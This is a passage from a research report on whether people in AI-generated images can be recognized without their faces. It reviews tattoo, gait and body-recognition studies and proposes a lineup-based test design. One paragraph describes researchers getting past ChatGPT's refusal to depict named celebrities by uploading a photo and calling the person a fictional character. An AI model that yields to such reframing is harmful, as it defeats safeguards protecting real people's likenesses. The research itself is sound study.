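All the algorithms did badly on very faint tattoos. Those from the Chinese Academy of Sciences also did badly on very dark skin, while MorphoTrak's were not affected much. The tattoos that the software failed to detect were mostly small or were low-contrast designs on very dark skin. The measure of skin brightness was crude because it used the bottom row of pixels around each tattoo, which sometimes included clothing. Even so, a likeness test that relied on tattoo matching could miss more pictures of dark-skinned people.

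NIST did not report false match rates, because different people can have nearly identical tattoos and removing all such pairs would have taken too much work. Simple marks such as teardrops and dots were hard to match, and software confused tattoos with similar lettering. Swallows are a common design, so the tattoo's placement on the singer's left shoulder blade and the details of the drawing would have to provide much of her roughly 16 bits.

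These results are also old. NIST's *Tattoo Recognition Technology-Evaluation (Tatt-E)*, the web page for the second test, lists no report after 2018, and image-matching software has improved greatly since then. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms, AI-driven tattoo recognition* reports that the FBI's national system still searched tattoos only by text description in late 2025, though the agency was exploring image matching.

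NIST's tests didn't cover scars or birthmarks, and there seems to be no public test of similar size that does. This gap matters because the TAKE IT DOWN Act uses a unique birthmark as its example of a feature that can make someone identifiable.

### Ears, hands and foreheads

Small body parts can be distinctive in close-up, but their size reveals little. InDaily reports that ear length in Lucas's sample varied by only 35 millimeters. Someone who could measure an ear in a photograph to within 5 millimeters could sort ears into at most seven length categories, which provides less than 3 bits of information. The folds of the ear may well be more informative than its length.

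Hands are harder to assess. Hand geometry is an established biometric, one of the strong identifiers that soft traits were meant to support, but scanners measure a hand in a fixed position. A hand in a generated picture may be gripping a microphone with half its fingers hidden. NIST's tattoo software even matched pictures of different people because both showed a fist.

*Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a patch of skin can reveal. It describes a model trained on the forehead creases visible above a mask, using 4,964 images of 247 people. The model's equal error rate was 8.3%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 8.3% of different-person pairs and missed 8.3% of same-person pairs. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, it recognized 54% of same-person pairs.

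They also asked general multimodal models to compare foreheads step by step. The best, GPT-4o, had an equal error rate of 18.2%, though on a sample with only 50 true pairs per dataset. Sharma and colleagues note that nobody has properly established how stable forehead creases are over time. The creases would help identify a masked person in a generated picture only if the generator copied them instead of smoothing the skin.

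### Gait

Gait recognition applies to generated video. The software usually reduces each frame to a silhouette or a set of joint positions, and a network turns the sequence into an embedding. *On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025) describes both body shape and limb movement as identifying features of gait, so a gait score from silhouettes partly measures build.

Gait recognition accuracy has risen quickly on large datasets of people filmed in real-world settings. *DPAGait* (2026) gives the sizes of the main datasets, and *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) lists rank-1 scores for earlier methods.

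| Collection | People | GaitSet (2019) | GaitBase (2023) | DyGait (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREW | 26,000 | 46.3% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| Gait3D | 4,000 | 36.7% | 64.6% | 66.3% |

These systems can still recognize people who have changed clothes. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reached 64.8% on the changed-clothes part of SUSTech1K, which has 1,050 people. *MHRGait* (2026) used only estimated body pose, not the outline of the clothes, and raised the best average for pose-only methods on the clothes-changing collection CCPG from 60.4% to 68.2%. CCPG has only 200 people, though, which makes it easier to find the right person.

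The same systems do much worse on unfamiliar footage. *GaitFace* (2026) tested leading models on its own long-distance recordings, and none generalized satisfactorily. *StablePrivacy* (2026) found that GaitBase, after training on GREW, identified 60.1% of people in GREW but only 24.7% in MARS, a collection of pedestrian videos. Generated video would also be unfamiliar, so a low gait score on it would be weak evidence that the walk differs from the real person's.

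*StablePrivacy* mainly presents a method for replacing everyone in a video with a generated person who keeps the original's movements. GaitBase still identified 13.0% of the original people after the replacement, a little over half its rate on the untouched videos. The new people had different faces and clothes, so the poses still contained some identifying information.

Suppose someone films an actor walking and uses the recording to animate a picture of the singer. The video may show the singer's braid and tattoo with the actor's gait, and gait software could match it to the actor. A tester who relied on gait would then miss the likeness, even if every fan recognized the singer.

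General video models may have the opposite weakness. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) found that they could learn to recognize people by their movements from silhouettes or skeletons alone, but relied on appearance when it was available. Such a model would probably judge the video of the singer by her looks and ignore the borrowed walk. That would give the right answer here, but the model wouldn't detect a video that put her distinctive walk on an invented body.

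### Which traits generators reproduce

A trait can identify someone in a synthetic picture only if the generator reproduces it. Most tests of personalization (making a generator depict a particular person) measure only the face. Ren and colleagues use face-embedding similarity as their primary measure of identity, as does Yuan. *Proteus-ID* (2025), which makes videos of a person from a reference image, scores identity with two face-matching networks. Its motion score measures how much people move, not whether they move like the person in the reference.

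Some generators, such as *Visual Persona* (2025), try to preserve a person's whole appearance, including the outfit. *Visual Persona* works from one photograph and encodes regions of the body separately, because earlier methods had concentrated on the face. It could appear to succeed by copying the jacket while getting the shoulders wrong. Bui-Huynh and colleagues note that generators that preserve identity tend to entangle it with hairstyle, which makes it difficult to change one without the other, and that tools that transfer a new hairstyle often distort the face.

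Some animation research has studied build and movement. *IAM* (2026) generates a moving body from an action prompt and a description of the person, adapting both proportions and style of movement. In its visual comparisons, an earlier system, Shape My Moves, preserved body shape less accurately. But a description such as "tall and heavily built" only lists soft traits, so matching it is much easier than reproducing one particular tall, heavy man. *AssetGen* (2026) scores full-body fidelity to a reference image, but for 3D characters, and its hand test measures anatomical correctness rather than identity.

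Fidelity to a real person's tattoos, ears, hands or gait therefore remains largely unmeasured, as does fidelity to build apart from clothing. The re-identification scores that Xiao and colleagues computed for generated pictures combine all of these with the outfit. The gap is most serious for tattoos, because an exact copy of the singer's swallow tattoo may reveal more about her identity than her hair and build together, while a blurred bird reveals very little. None of the personalization scores described here would reliably distinguish the exact copy from the blurred one.

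## Experiments on how people recognize people without the face

A braid or a tattoo may be rare enough to identify someone, but viewers can recognize the person from it only if they notice it and know whose it is. Psychologists have measured how well people recognize each other without the face, almost always using photographs or videos of real people. Some experiments suggest that people are good at it, and others that they are barely better than chance. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks.

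In some experiments, observers try to name a person they already know. In others, they see two pictures of strangers and decide whether both show the same person. The singer's brother would be naming a familiar person, while a content reviewer who has never heard of her would be matching strangers.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest measure is the percentage of correct answers, but it depends on how readily an observer answers "same." A reviewer who answers "same" for all 100 pairs of pictures scores 50% if half the pairs show the same person twice, and 90% if 90 of them do.

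Psychologists avoid this by counting two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of same-person pairs that the observer calls "same". The false alarm rate, F, is the share of different-person pairs that the observer calls "same", so it is the human version of a false accept rate. They combine the two into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and −1 for about 16%. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. An observer who says "same" equally often for both kinds of pair has a d′ of 0, however high the hit rate.

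d′ can't be calculated directly for the reviewer who always says "same", because z of 100% is infinite. Demanet, Dhont and colleagues (2007), in *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media*, use a standard fix, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The reviewer's rates both become 50.5/51, so d′ is 0, as it should be. The paper reports response bias separately, as a number that is negative for observers who say yes too readily and positive for cautious ones. When the task is naming, a hit is a correct name for a known person, and a false alarm is a name given to a stranger.

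### How much familiarity helps

*Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (Burton, Wilson and colleagues, 1999) used footage of 20 lecturers walking past the cheap security camera at the entrance to the psychology department in Glasgow. Sixty people each watched ten of the clips twice, then looked at good photographs of all 20 lecturers and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each had appeared. Twenty were psychology students whom all the lecturers had taught, 20 were students from other departments, and 20 were police officers with an average of 13.5 years of service.

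The psychology students were very accurate and mostly used the ends of the scale. The other students did poorly. The police officers did no better, and their experience in identifying people did not make up for not knowing these people.

People often make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even with high-quality images. Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, asked people to find an unfamiliar face from high-quality video in an array of photographs. Burton and colleagues report that observers chose wrongly about a quarter of the time, even when the right person was always among ten photographs and the pose was the same. They also describe an experiment by Kemp, Towell and Pike in which supermarket cashiers checked shoppers against small photographs on credit cards. The cashiers caught 36% of the false cards when the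 photograph resembled the shopper and 66% when it bore no particular resemblance.

*Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) describes a study in which people recognized more than half of a set of familiar faces blurred to the equivalent of 7 by 10 pixels. In a generated picture 1,536 pixels tall, a face 10 pixels high takes up less than 1% of the height. A face matcher would probably not detect a face that small, but a friend might recognize the person from the face alone, so "no face detected" doesn't always mean that the picture contains no facial information for a human observer.

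### Familiar people with the head hidden

Burton and colleagues assumed that the psychology students had recognized people by their bodies, clothes or gait, because the footage showed faces so poorly. To test this, they filmed ten lecturers and five visitors walking through the same door and edited the clips in three ways. A black rectangle covered the head in one version and the body in another. The third replaced the continuous video with seven still frames, which made gait hard to perceive. Twenty-five psychology students then tried to identify everyone in the clips.

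Across all the versions, including the unedited one, the students correctly identified 73% of the lecturers and correctly rejected 92% of the visitors. Hiding the body or the walk lowered accuracy slightly, while hiding the head lowered it sharply. Students whose first clip of a lecturer had the head hidden were extremely inaccurate, even though they could see the lecturer's build, gait and clothes.

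This result gives reason to doubt that friends will recognize a person from behind. But the experiment was a harder test, because the rectangle hid hair and head shape as well as the face, and the camera was too poor to show details such as a small tattoo. Students also know their lecturers less well than Ira Cohen knew his wife and daughter, whom he recognized from behind in a magazine. No one appears to have published the same experiment with sharp pictures of spouses or siblings.

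The task was also easier because the students knew that the camera was in their own department and that they would probably see its staff. Picking one person out of ten takes only 3.3 bits of information, so the setting had already provided most of the information needed to identify someone before a clip began. Burton and colleagues point out that nobody knew whether the students would have recognized the same lecturers in security footage of a crime, or a television star who happened to walk into the department.

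### Matching strangers when the face fails

The best-known evidence that people use the body to recognize others comes from a matching task in *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* (Rice, Phillips and colleagues, 2013). The researchers used face-recognition software to select pairs of photographs in which the face was almost useless for identification. Some pairs showed one person who looked very different in each photograph, and others showed two people who looked very similar. College students saw each pair side by side and judged whether it showed the same person.

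The students were accurate when they could see the whole person, but close to chance when they could see only the face. When the researchers removed the faces, the students were exactly as accurate as when they saw the whole person, so seeing the face had not measurably improved their accuracy.

The students did not realize this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying People by Their Bodies When Faces Are No Help*, they said afterward that they had used the nose, face shape, ears, mouth and eyes, but an eye tracker showed that they had spent relatively more time looking at the body when the face was uninformative. A tester who asks people how they recognized the singer may therefore get sincere but wrong answers. Hiding the braid and counting how many people still name her would give better evidence.

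Rice and colleagues picked pairs whose faces misled the software, but two people with similar faces may well differ in build. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people generally recognize bodies about as well as faces. The pictures without faces also kept the hair and the outline of the face, as Simhi and Yovel (2020) point out in *Can we recognize people based on their body-alone*. This makes the experiment more like seeing someone with a turned head than Burton's experiment, in which a black rectangle covered both.

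In *The role of the face and body in person identification*, Phillips, Rice and O'Toole also used software scores to sort images by the quality of the identity information in the face, but with a wider range of pictures. When that information was good or moderate, people identified others better from the face than from the body. When it was poor, they did equally well with the face, the body and the whole person.

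Robbins and Coltheart (2012), in *The effects of inversion and familiarity on face versus body cues*, found that observers who had to choose between face and body cues relied more on the face, both for people they had learned to recognize and for strangers. But observers also matched headless bodies very accurately. Turning the pictures upside down made bodies harder to recognize, as it does faces, which suggests that people perceive a body as a whole rather than part by part. If so, soft-biometric calculations, which add up the identifying power of height, build and hair separately, are a poor model of how a friend recognizes someone.

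Simhi and Yovel found that recognition was much worse for headless bodies. In each trial, observers watched a video of someone walking toward them and then judged whether the next picture or video showed the same person. To make the task hard, the researchers paired people of the same sex who looked roughly alike and used recordings of the same person made on different occasions, up to six months apart. The recordings showed 45 people, and each condition had 15 observers.

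| Shown after the video | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One still, headless body | 58% | 52% | 0.15 |
| One still, body with a generic computer-made head | 59% | 44% | 0.42 |
| Four stills, headless body | 71% | 45% | 0.74 |
| Video, headless body | 75% | 34% | 1.23 |
| Video, body with a blurred head | 78% | 33% | 1.31 |
| One still, face only | 79% | 24% | 1.66 |

For the single headless still, z(0.58) is 0.20 and z(0.52) is 0.05, so d′ is 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other d′ values differ slightly from those calculated from the table's rates because Simhi and Yovel calculated d′ for each observer and then averaged.

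The generic head seemed to help observers, even though it contained no information about the person and they knew this. Its effect was statistically significant on a measure that also uses observers' confidence, but not on d′. Simhi and Yovel suggest that seeing a whole person may activate brain processes that seeing a headless body does not. If so, strangers could find a generated picture cropped at the chin harder to match than one showing the person from behind, and not only because the crop removes the hair.

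Observers in both studies of bodies did not know the people shown, and the studies' results probably differ because of the pictures used. The body is enough for recognition when clothes and hairstyle stay the same and the alternatives look different, but not when the alternatives look similar and the pictures were taken months apart. Re-identification software also loses accuracy when people change clothes, so the human and machine results agree at least in direction.

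### Approaching people and moving dots

A person's face is often too small to see at first and becomes clearer as they come closer. Hahn, O'Toole and Phillips (2016), in *Dissecting the time course of person recognition in natural viewing environments*, studied how recognition develops during this approach. According to their poster on the experiments, *Recognizing Whole People in Natural Environments*, observers first became familiar with 30 people through 120 videos of them walking, talking, smiling and turning their heads. The observers then watched eight-second videos of people approaching the camera and rated at three points how sure they were that the person was familiar.

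Accuracy improved as the person came closer, but observers who saw only the last third of the video did as well as those who saw all of it. They seemed to judge from the best view available at the moment rather than add up evidence along the way.

In another experiment, 33 observers saw the whole person, 18 saw only the face and 15 saw only the body. As the person approached, accuracy rose for observers who saw the whole person or only the face. Those who saw only the body became more confident but not more accurate, and they were less accurate overall. They also answered fastest when observers could answer whenever they felt ready. A fan who quickly and confidently says that a faceless picture shows the singer could therefore still be wrong.

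People can sometimes recognize someone they know from movement alone. To test this, researchers attach lights or reflective patches to a person's joints and film in the dark, so that viewers see only moving dots. Cutting and Kozlowski (1977) showed such films to people who knew the six walkers. The viewers named the right walker 38% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Loula and colleagues (2005) had people watch dot displays of themselves, their friends and strangers performing various actions. People recognized themselves best and their friends better than chance, but recognized strangers no better than chance. When the researchers froze the dots into a still image, recognition fell to chance.

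Movement also helps people recognize others from ordinary video of their bodies. In Simhi and Yovel's experiment, d′ for headless bodies rose from 0.74 with four stills to 1.23 with video, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. However, Robbins and Coltheart found no benefit from movement in a later study in which a large hat covered the head.

The dot experiments suggest that knowing the singer's walk would barely help her friends recognize her in a generated still. The image shows her posture, but in the frozen displays the arrangement of the joints alone wasn't enough for recognition. A generated video that gave her an actor's walk might even make her friends doubt a likeness they would have accepted in a still.

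Screening observers with a face-recognition test would be a weak way to find good judges of faceless pictures. Noyes, Hill and O'Toole (2018), in *Face recognition ability does not predict person identification performance*, gave observers a standard face-matching test and then asked them to match other people by face, by body and by movement. A person's score on the standard test did not predict well how they did on the other tasks. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) reports that officers chosen for exceptional face recognition kept only part of their advantage when the face was not visible.

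### When hair and setting override a clear face

In all the experiments so far, the body substitutes for a face that people cannot see properly. An altered photograph shows that other cues can outweigh the face even when it is clear. In the 1990s, Sinha and Poggio altered a picture of Bill Clinton with his vice president, Al Gore, standing behind him, replacing Gore's eyes, nose and mouth with Clinton's. Scientific American's *Illusions Unmask Our "Face Sense"* describes the result as another Clinton with Gore's hair, but at first sight people see Clinton and Gore.

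The photograph is a demonstration, so it has no recognition rate. Because it changes only one thing, we also can't tell whether viewers named Gore because of his hair, the shape of his head, his suit or his usual place behind the president. A stranger with Gore's hair in another setting might not remind anyone of him. The same uncertainty applies to multimodal models that named John F. Kennedy in a photograph with someone else's face.

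This matters for testing because a face matcher would probably match the second man in the picture to Clinton, while most viewers would say he is Gore. Both answers are partly right, since the software measured the facial features correctly and the viewers recognized everything else.

*A descriptive study on misidentifications of a person as a familiar person* asked people about occasions in daily life when they had taken someone for a person they knew. They remembered the two people's faces as less similar than their hairstyles and builds, and their clothing as not very similar either. In an older study by Young and colleagues, people attributed about 30% of their mistakes to the face, a rate similar to that for hair and higher than for build or clothing. Both studies suggest that hair is important, but they rely on what people remember and believe about their own mistakes, which the eye-tracking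 results give some reason to doubt.

### Blurred and pixelated photographs

Television and newspapers hide faces to protect people, and several researchers have tested whether this works. Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity of Familiar Faces*, showed people short television clips of celebrities, with at least the head and shoulders in view and the face pixelated or blurred. As Demanet and colleagues report, viewers named 55% of the celebrities when the face was 10 pixels wide and 78% when it was 20 pixels wide. Celebrities were easier to recognize in moving clips than in stills, but even with heavy masking people recognized at least 35% of the stills.

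Lander and colleagues suspected that haircuts and glasses were revealing people's identities. Demanet and colleagues tested this by pixelating the face, the whole head including the hair, or the head and shoulders in photographs of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people. Each image had 8, 14 or 20 pixels across the face. The 36 participants in the analysis had three seconds to look at each picture, and the researchers counted only the celebrities each participant could name from an unmasked photograph.

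Across all conditions, viewers named 55.4% of the celebrities they knew and gave a name to 7.8% of the strangers, a d′ of roughly 1.5. Coarser pixels and larger masks both reduced recognition, but no combination prevented it completely. The two effects interacted because hair and clothes helped more as the face became coarser, making up for part of what viewers lost. This is one of the few experiments that measure what hair and clothes add to a face that viewers can hardly see.

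Demanet and colleagues also criticize how journalists check their own masking. An editor judges from the picture whether the person is still recognizable, but usually doesn't know the person. An evaluator who inspects generated pictures of private people and finds nobody recognizable has the same problem.

Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, tested whether people could identify strangers. They placed 14 people, one at a time, in group photographs and hid either the face or the whole body in one of eight ways, including blur, a solid box, a cartoon-like avatar and complete removal. The 271 online participants tried to identify the person by choosing one of three ID photographs of similar-looking people or "none of the above."

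Blurring and pixelating, the methods people see most often, were ineffective, but replacing the person with an avatar or removing them worked. Participants had ID photographs beside the picture, so the test measures how well people match a picture to a photograph rather than recognition from memory.

Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people looked at photographs of their own friends with the faces blurred. They failed to recognize the friend in 82.7% of the pictures and succeeded in 17.3%. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 generated pictures of the singer had no face. At the 17.3% rate, her friends and relatives would recognize about 69 of those 400, instead of the assumed 120. Then 7.5% of the 1,000 pictures would be recognizable, still more than twelve times the rate measured by face matching.

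Lander's viewers recognized masked celebrities far more often than these people recognized their friends. Celebrities may be easier to recognize because everyone has seen so many pictures of them, or the difference may come from the photographs and the strength of the blur. *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) compared the two groups in one experiment, using ten celebrities and ten fellow students of the participants. Masking hid the identities of both groups equally well, although the researchers thought this might be due to the type of acquaintances they used. Participants may know fellow students only slightly, and a close relative might give a different result.

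### Generated pictures of familiar people

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can recognize someone they know in generated pictures with the face hidden. In the closest work, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to make new pictures of 100 celebrities with their faces visible, and tested whether people could tell them from photographs.

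ChatGPT refused requests that named a celebrity, so the researchers uploaded a photograph and described the person as a fictional character called Alex, as their supplementary materials show. The model still refused occasionally, for example with Tom Hanks, and the researchers replaced those celebrities with others. They cropped every picture to the head and neck. For each one, the 115 participants saw the celebrity's name and judged whether the picture was a real photo or computer-generated.

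Participants were right 52% of the time, with a d′ of 0.10, which is no better than guessing. They correctly accepted about 70% of the real photographs but identified only about 32% of the generated ones. As familiarity with the celebrity went from lowest to highest, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on real photographs and fell slightly, from 34% to 29%, on generated ones.

In another experiment, participants saw each picture between two photographs labeled as real and spotted about 56% of the generated pictures. The comparison photographs helped considerably, but familiarity, which had greatly helped Burton's students identify their lecturers, made little difference in this task.

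Kramer and colleagues suggest that people who know a face well have learned to accept a wide range of variation in it, so a generated picture with a small error still looks to them like the person on a different day. If that holds for bodies, a friend of the singer might overlook slightly broad shoulders that re-identification software would count against a match. This is plausible, but the idea has been tested only on faces.

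The experiment gives some indirect evidence about likeness. Participants who thought a generated picture didn't look like the named actor had a good reason to answer "computer-generated", and most participants didn't give that answer. But seeing the name may have made a moderate resemblance look convincing, and without it some participants might not have recognized the actor.

For now, we have to infer from photographs how recognizable generated people are without their faces, which could lead us to overestimate or underestimate it. A generator may get someone's build wrong, but it may also exaggerate their most distinctive features. Sinha and colleagues report that people recognize caricatured faces at least as well as accurate ones, that the advantage is greatest when the image is poor, and that a similar effect exists for objects other than faces. A generated singer with a longer braid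 and a more pronounced lean might be easier to recognize from behind than the real singer.

### Few people, and often famous ones

Most of these experiments depicted few people. Burton's second experiment had ten lecturers, the dot films had six walkers, and Li and colleagues used 14 people. One lecturer with an unusual walk could change Burton's result by ten percentage points. Adding observers doesn't solve this, because they all see the same ten people. If friends recognized 3 out of 10 people, the 95% confidence interval for the population would run from about 7% to 65%. With 30 out of 100, it would run from about 21% to 40%.

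Small sets also make guessing easier, as with the lecturers, and researchers can make any set easy or hard by choosing who is in it. Simhi and Yovel's d′ of 0.15 for a headless still image applies to pairs of people who look alike. It would presumably be higher for a random pair of passers-by, and even higher for the singer and a bald man.

Studies with celebrities are convenient because many observers know the same people, but the results may not carry over to private individuals. People know actors mainly from pictures of their faces, often in close-up, and may have little idea of how they stand or what they look like from behind. They may know these things well about friends and family, whom they have watched walk away hundreds of times. Image generators can reproduce famous people from a name alone, so a study of generated celebrities could overstate how often a local teacher would be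 recognizable in images generated from only a name. It could also understate how easily the teacher's family would recognize an image made from an uploaded photograph.

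## How a test of likeness without the face could be designed

A test that avoids the weaknesses of the experiments with photographs would show generated pictures of private people to their friends and relatives. Police lineups and forensic image comparison offer solutions to several problems such a test would face.

### Volunteers and stand-ins

The tester first recruits volunteers, say 100 adults who agree to let an image generator depict them and can each bring ten friends or relatives as judges. The tester takes new photographs of the volunteers, because a generator or a machine judge may have been trained on older ones from the web.

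Each volunteer also needs a stand-in, another consenting person who fits the same short description, such as "slim woman in her thirties with long red hair". The generator gets photographs of both people and the same instructions for each, such as showing the person walking away through a train station. If a volunteer's friends pick the stand-in's images as often as hers, they are recognizing the description and not the person. Half of the instructions should keep the clothes in the photographs and half should change them, because copied clothes can raise recognition a lot.

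Famous people need a different control because a generator can depict them from a name alone. Alper and colleagues paired each real name with a similar made-up one. To check whether this was a fair comparison, they compared pictures made from the least famous tenth of the real names with pictures made from the paired invented names, and could hardly tell them apart. A made-up name therefore works about as well as the name of a real person whom the generator has never learned.

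Some prompts will produce no image. Hoag and colleagues record each result as a refusal, an image with nothing recognizable, or an image with something recognizable, and they divide the number of recognizable images by the total number of prompts. That rate falls when a generator refuses more often. A likeness test should report refusals separately, because they provide no information about the images the generator does make.

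### Five versions of each picture

The tester then prepares five versions of each picture to find out which cues people are using.

| Version | What stays visible | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Everything | Recognizability of the picture as a user would post it |
| Face hidden | Hair, body, clothes and scene | What remains when a face matcher has nothing to score |
| Head only | Face, hair and head shape | The head without help from clothes or scene |
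| Body only | Build, posture, marks and clothes | The body without help from head or scene |
| Scene only | The setting, with the person covered | How far the setting gives the person away |

The tester should cover the face with a solid box, because a trained recognizer can use the information that blur leaves. For the head-only and body-only versions, the tester can replace the background with an unrelated one, as Wang and colleagues did in training their whole-head model. In the scene-only version, a rectangle should cover the person, since a person-shaped hole would reveal their build. The tester should decide in advance whether long hair counts as head or body, because the singer's braid hangs well below her head. The test should also include pictures generated from behind, since a box over the face is a poor substitute for a turned head.

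A test of likeness without the face needs a separate control for clothing. In *Global interlaboratory study*, Meiklejohn, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 38 forensic practitioners and 44 laypeople to judge whether pairs of images had the same source. Each participant saw 20 pairs of faces, hands or clothes. The researchers cropped heads, necks and bodies out of the clothing images, most of which showed plain garments. The table gives the average probability that a participant rated a random same-source pair higher than a random different-source pair; guessing would score 0.5.

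| Images compared | Practitioners | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.943 | 0.867 |
| Hands | 0.993 | 0.941 |
| Clothes | 0.893 | 0.844 |

Laypeople matched clothes almost as well as faces. The three sets may have differed in difficulty, so the table can't be used to rank the cues, but it does show that people can match two pictures by a shirt alone. Some of the body-only pictures should therefore show the volunteer and the stand-in in identical clothes.

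### A fair lineup of six

In a police photo lineup, a witness sees the suspect among fillers, people the police know are innocent. A witness who is only guessing will usually pick a filler, which does little harm. Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces* that fillers should match the witness's description of the culprit rather than closely resemble the suspect. If everyone in the lineup looked nearly identical, even a witness with a good memory would have little basis for choosing.

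The lineup would contain six generated pictures, one made from the volunteer's photographs and five from photographs of other people who fit the same description. A friend would say whether any picture shows someone they know, and who it is. Showing one picture with six names instead would work badly, because a brother would choose the only name he knew. Strangers and machines would do the same lineup with labeled photographs of the volunteer beside it. Their results would be reported separately because they measure linking, while the friends' results measure naming.

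A distinctive mark makes a police lineup unfair if only the suspect has it, so investigators hide it or copy it onto the fillers. In a likeness test, the mark may be what identifies the person. Some lineups should therefore give the singer's swallow tattoo to all six women, and others only to her. The difference in recognition between the two kinds of lineup would measure how much the tattoo contributes.

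In half of the lineups, the stand-in should replace the volunteer, and the instructions should warn that the right person may be missing. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups* (Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 452 participants on lineups of eight faces that always included the right person. Participants chose correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, but the study can't show how often they would have picked an innocent suspect if the right person had been missing.

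Bell and colleagues did include lineups without the culprit. They showed 766 people a video of a staged crime and then lineups of six, and separated memory from luck with a simple model:

P(picking the culprit) = d + (1 − d) · [b + (1 − b) · g / 6]

Here d is the probability that the witness detects the culprit. If the witness doesn't, b is the probability of picking the culprit because that photograph stands out, and g is the probability of guessing among the six. When witnesses saw all six faces at once and the fillers were AI-generated, d was 0.24, g was 0.52 and b was indistinguishable from zero. The formula then gives 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.52 / 6 = 0.31, close to the 122 correct choices in 402 lineups. Memory accounts for about 24 of the 31 percentage points, and guessing accounts for the other 7.

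The near-zero b is encouraging because it means the real photograph of the suspect did not stand out among AI-generated fillers. In the likeness test, though, fillers made only from a written description could still look different from a picture made from an upload. Using real volunteers as fillers avoids this problem.

### Scoring above the control rate

In this invented example, 100 friends each see one lineup with the face hidden and must choose a picture. Guessing would be right one time in six, or 16.7%, and 30 of the friends are right. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in such a percentage, is

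√(0.167 × 0.833 / 100) = 0.037

The result is 13.3 percentage points above chance, or about 3.6 standard errors, which luck would rarely produce.

That figure assumes 100 independent answers. Suppose instead that ten viewers each judge ten lineups. A viewer who is good at the task, or who always picks the tallest person, affects ten answers at once. If answers from the same viewer have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error rises to 6.2 points, and the same result is only 2.1 standard errors above chance.

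Repeating images causes a similar problem. If all 100 friends judged one picture of one volunteer, the 30% would apply to that picture and be very weak evidence about the generator. Participants in the study by Dörsch and colleagues made 2,712 choices, but they all saw the same six lineups. Non-experts' accuracy ranged from 53.2% for the Asian man to 83.1% for the Black man. Adding viewers would not have shown whether accuracy differed between Asian and Black men in general or only between these two men.

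With 100 volunteers and ten friends each, the tester can avoid both problems. For each volunteer, five friends see a lineup that includes the volunteer, and each of them sees a different one of the five versions. The other five see the same versions with the stand-in instead. Every version gets 100 answers with the volunteer in the lineup and 100 with the stand-in, and each answer in a set comes from a different friend and concerns a different volunteer. Each friend sees only one version, because someone who had seen the whole picture could recognize the jacket in the next one.

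The lineups with stand-ins also provide a better baseline than one in six, because friends who expect to find the volunteer may pick whoever looks most similar. If 20 of 100 friends chose the stand-in, the same 30 correct answers would be only 10 points above the control rate, or about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of recognition. If viewers can answer "none of these", the control rate could also fall well below 16.7%.

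### From a choice to a likelihood ratio

A recognition rate describes the generator, but a reviewer may also want to know how much to trust one viewer's choice. Forensic examiners increasingly answer this kind of question with a likelihood ratio. According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, they are moving away from simply declaring a match. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of firearms evidence, defines the ratio as

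LR = P(decision | same source) / P(decision | different sources)

In the lineups of AI-generated fillers described above, witnesses picked the culprit in 122 of 402 lineups (30.3%) and an innocent suspect in 22 of 402 (5.5%). The likelihood ratio for choosing the suspect is the first rate divided by the second, or about 5.5. Multiplying the odds before the choice by this ratio gives the odds afterward. If a picture was equally likely to show the person or not, the odds become 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. If only one picture in 1,000 shows the person, the probability rises only to about 0.5%. The same choice is therefore good evidence when a user has uploaded the person's photograph, but very poor evidence in a search for unprompted likenesses.

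A tester can convert machine scores in the same way. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* describes fitting one distribution to scores from the same person and another to scores from different people. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at a given score divided by the height of the second. If the ArcFace scores that Rubab and colleagues measured on celebrity photographs follow bell curves, a score of 0.30 has a likelihood ratio of about 2, and a score of 0.44 about 61. For body scores, the tester would need to fit both curves to scores from generated pictures, one for volunteers and one for stand-ins. This would also show whether a re-identification score of 0.90 means a close likeness or only that both pictures show someone standing.

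Likelihood ratios are useful partly because verbal descriptions tend to overstate the strength of evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, calculated ratios from the answers of professional face examiners. The highest was about 27 in a NIST test and 50 in tests from ENFSI, a European network of forensic institutes, although the highest in two other sets of tests were 264 and 506. On one scale that examiners use, "strong support" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. The calculated ratios depend on how hard the test pairs were, and each examiner judged many pairs, so the answers weren't independent. Even so, a developer who calls a likeness "strong" or "weak" without giving a number risks the same overstatement.

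### Metrics that already separate face and body

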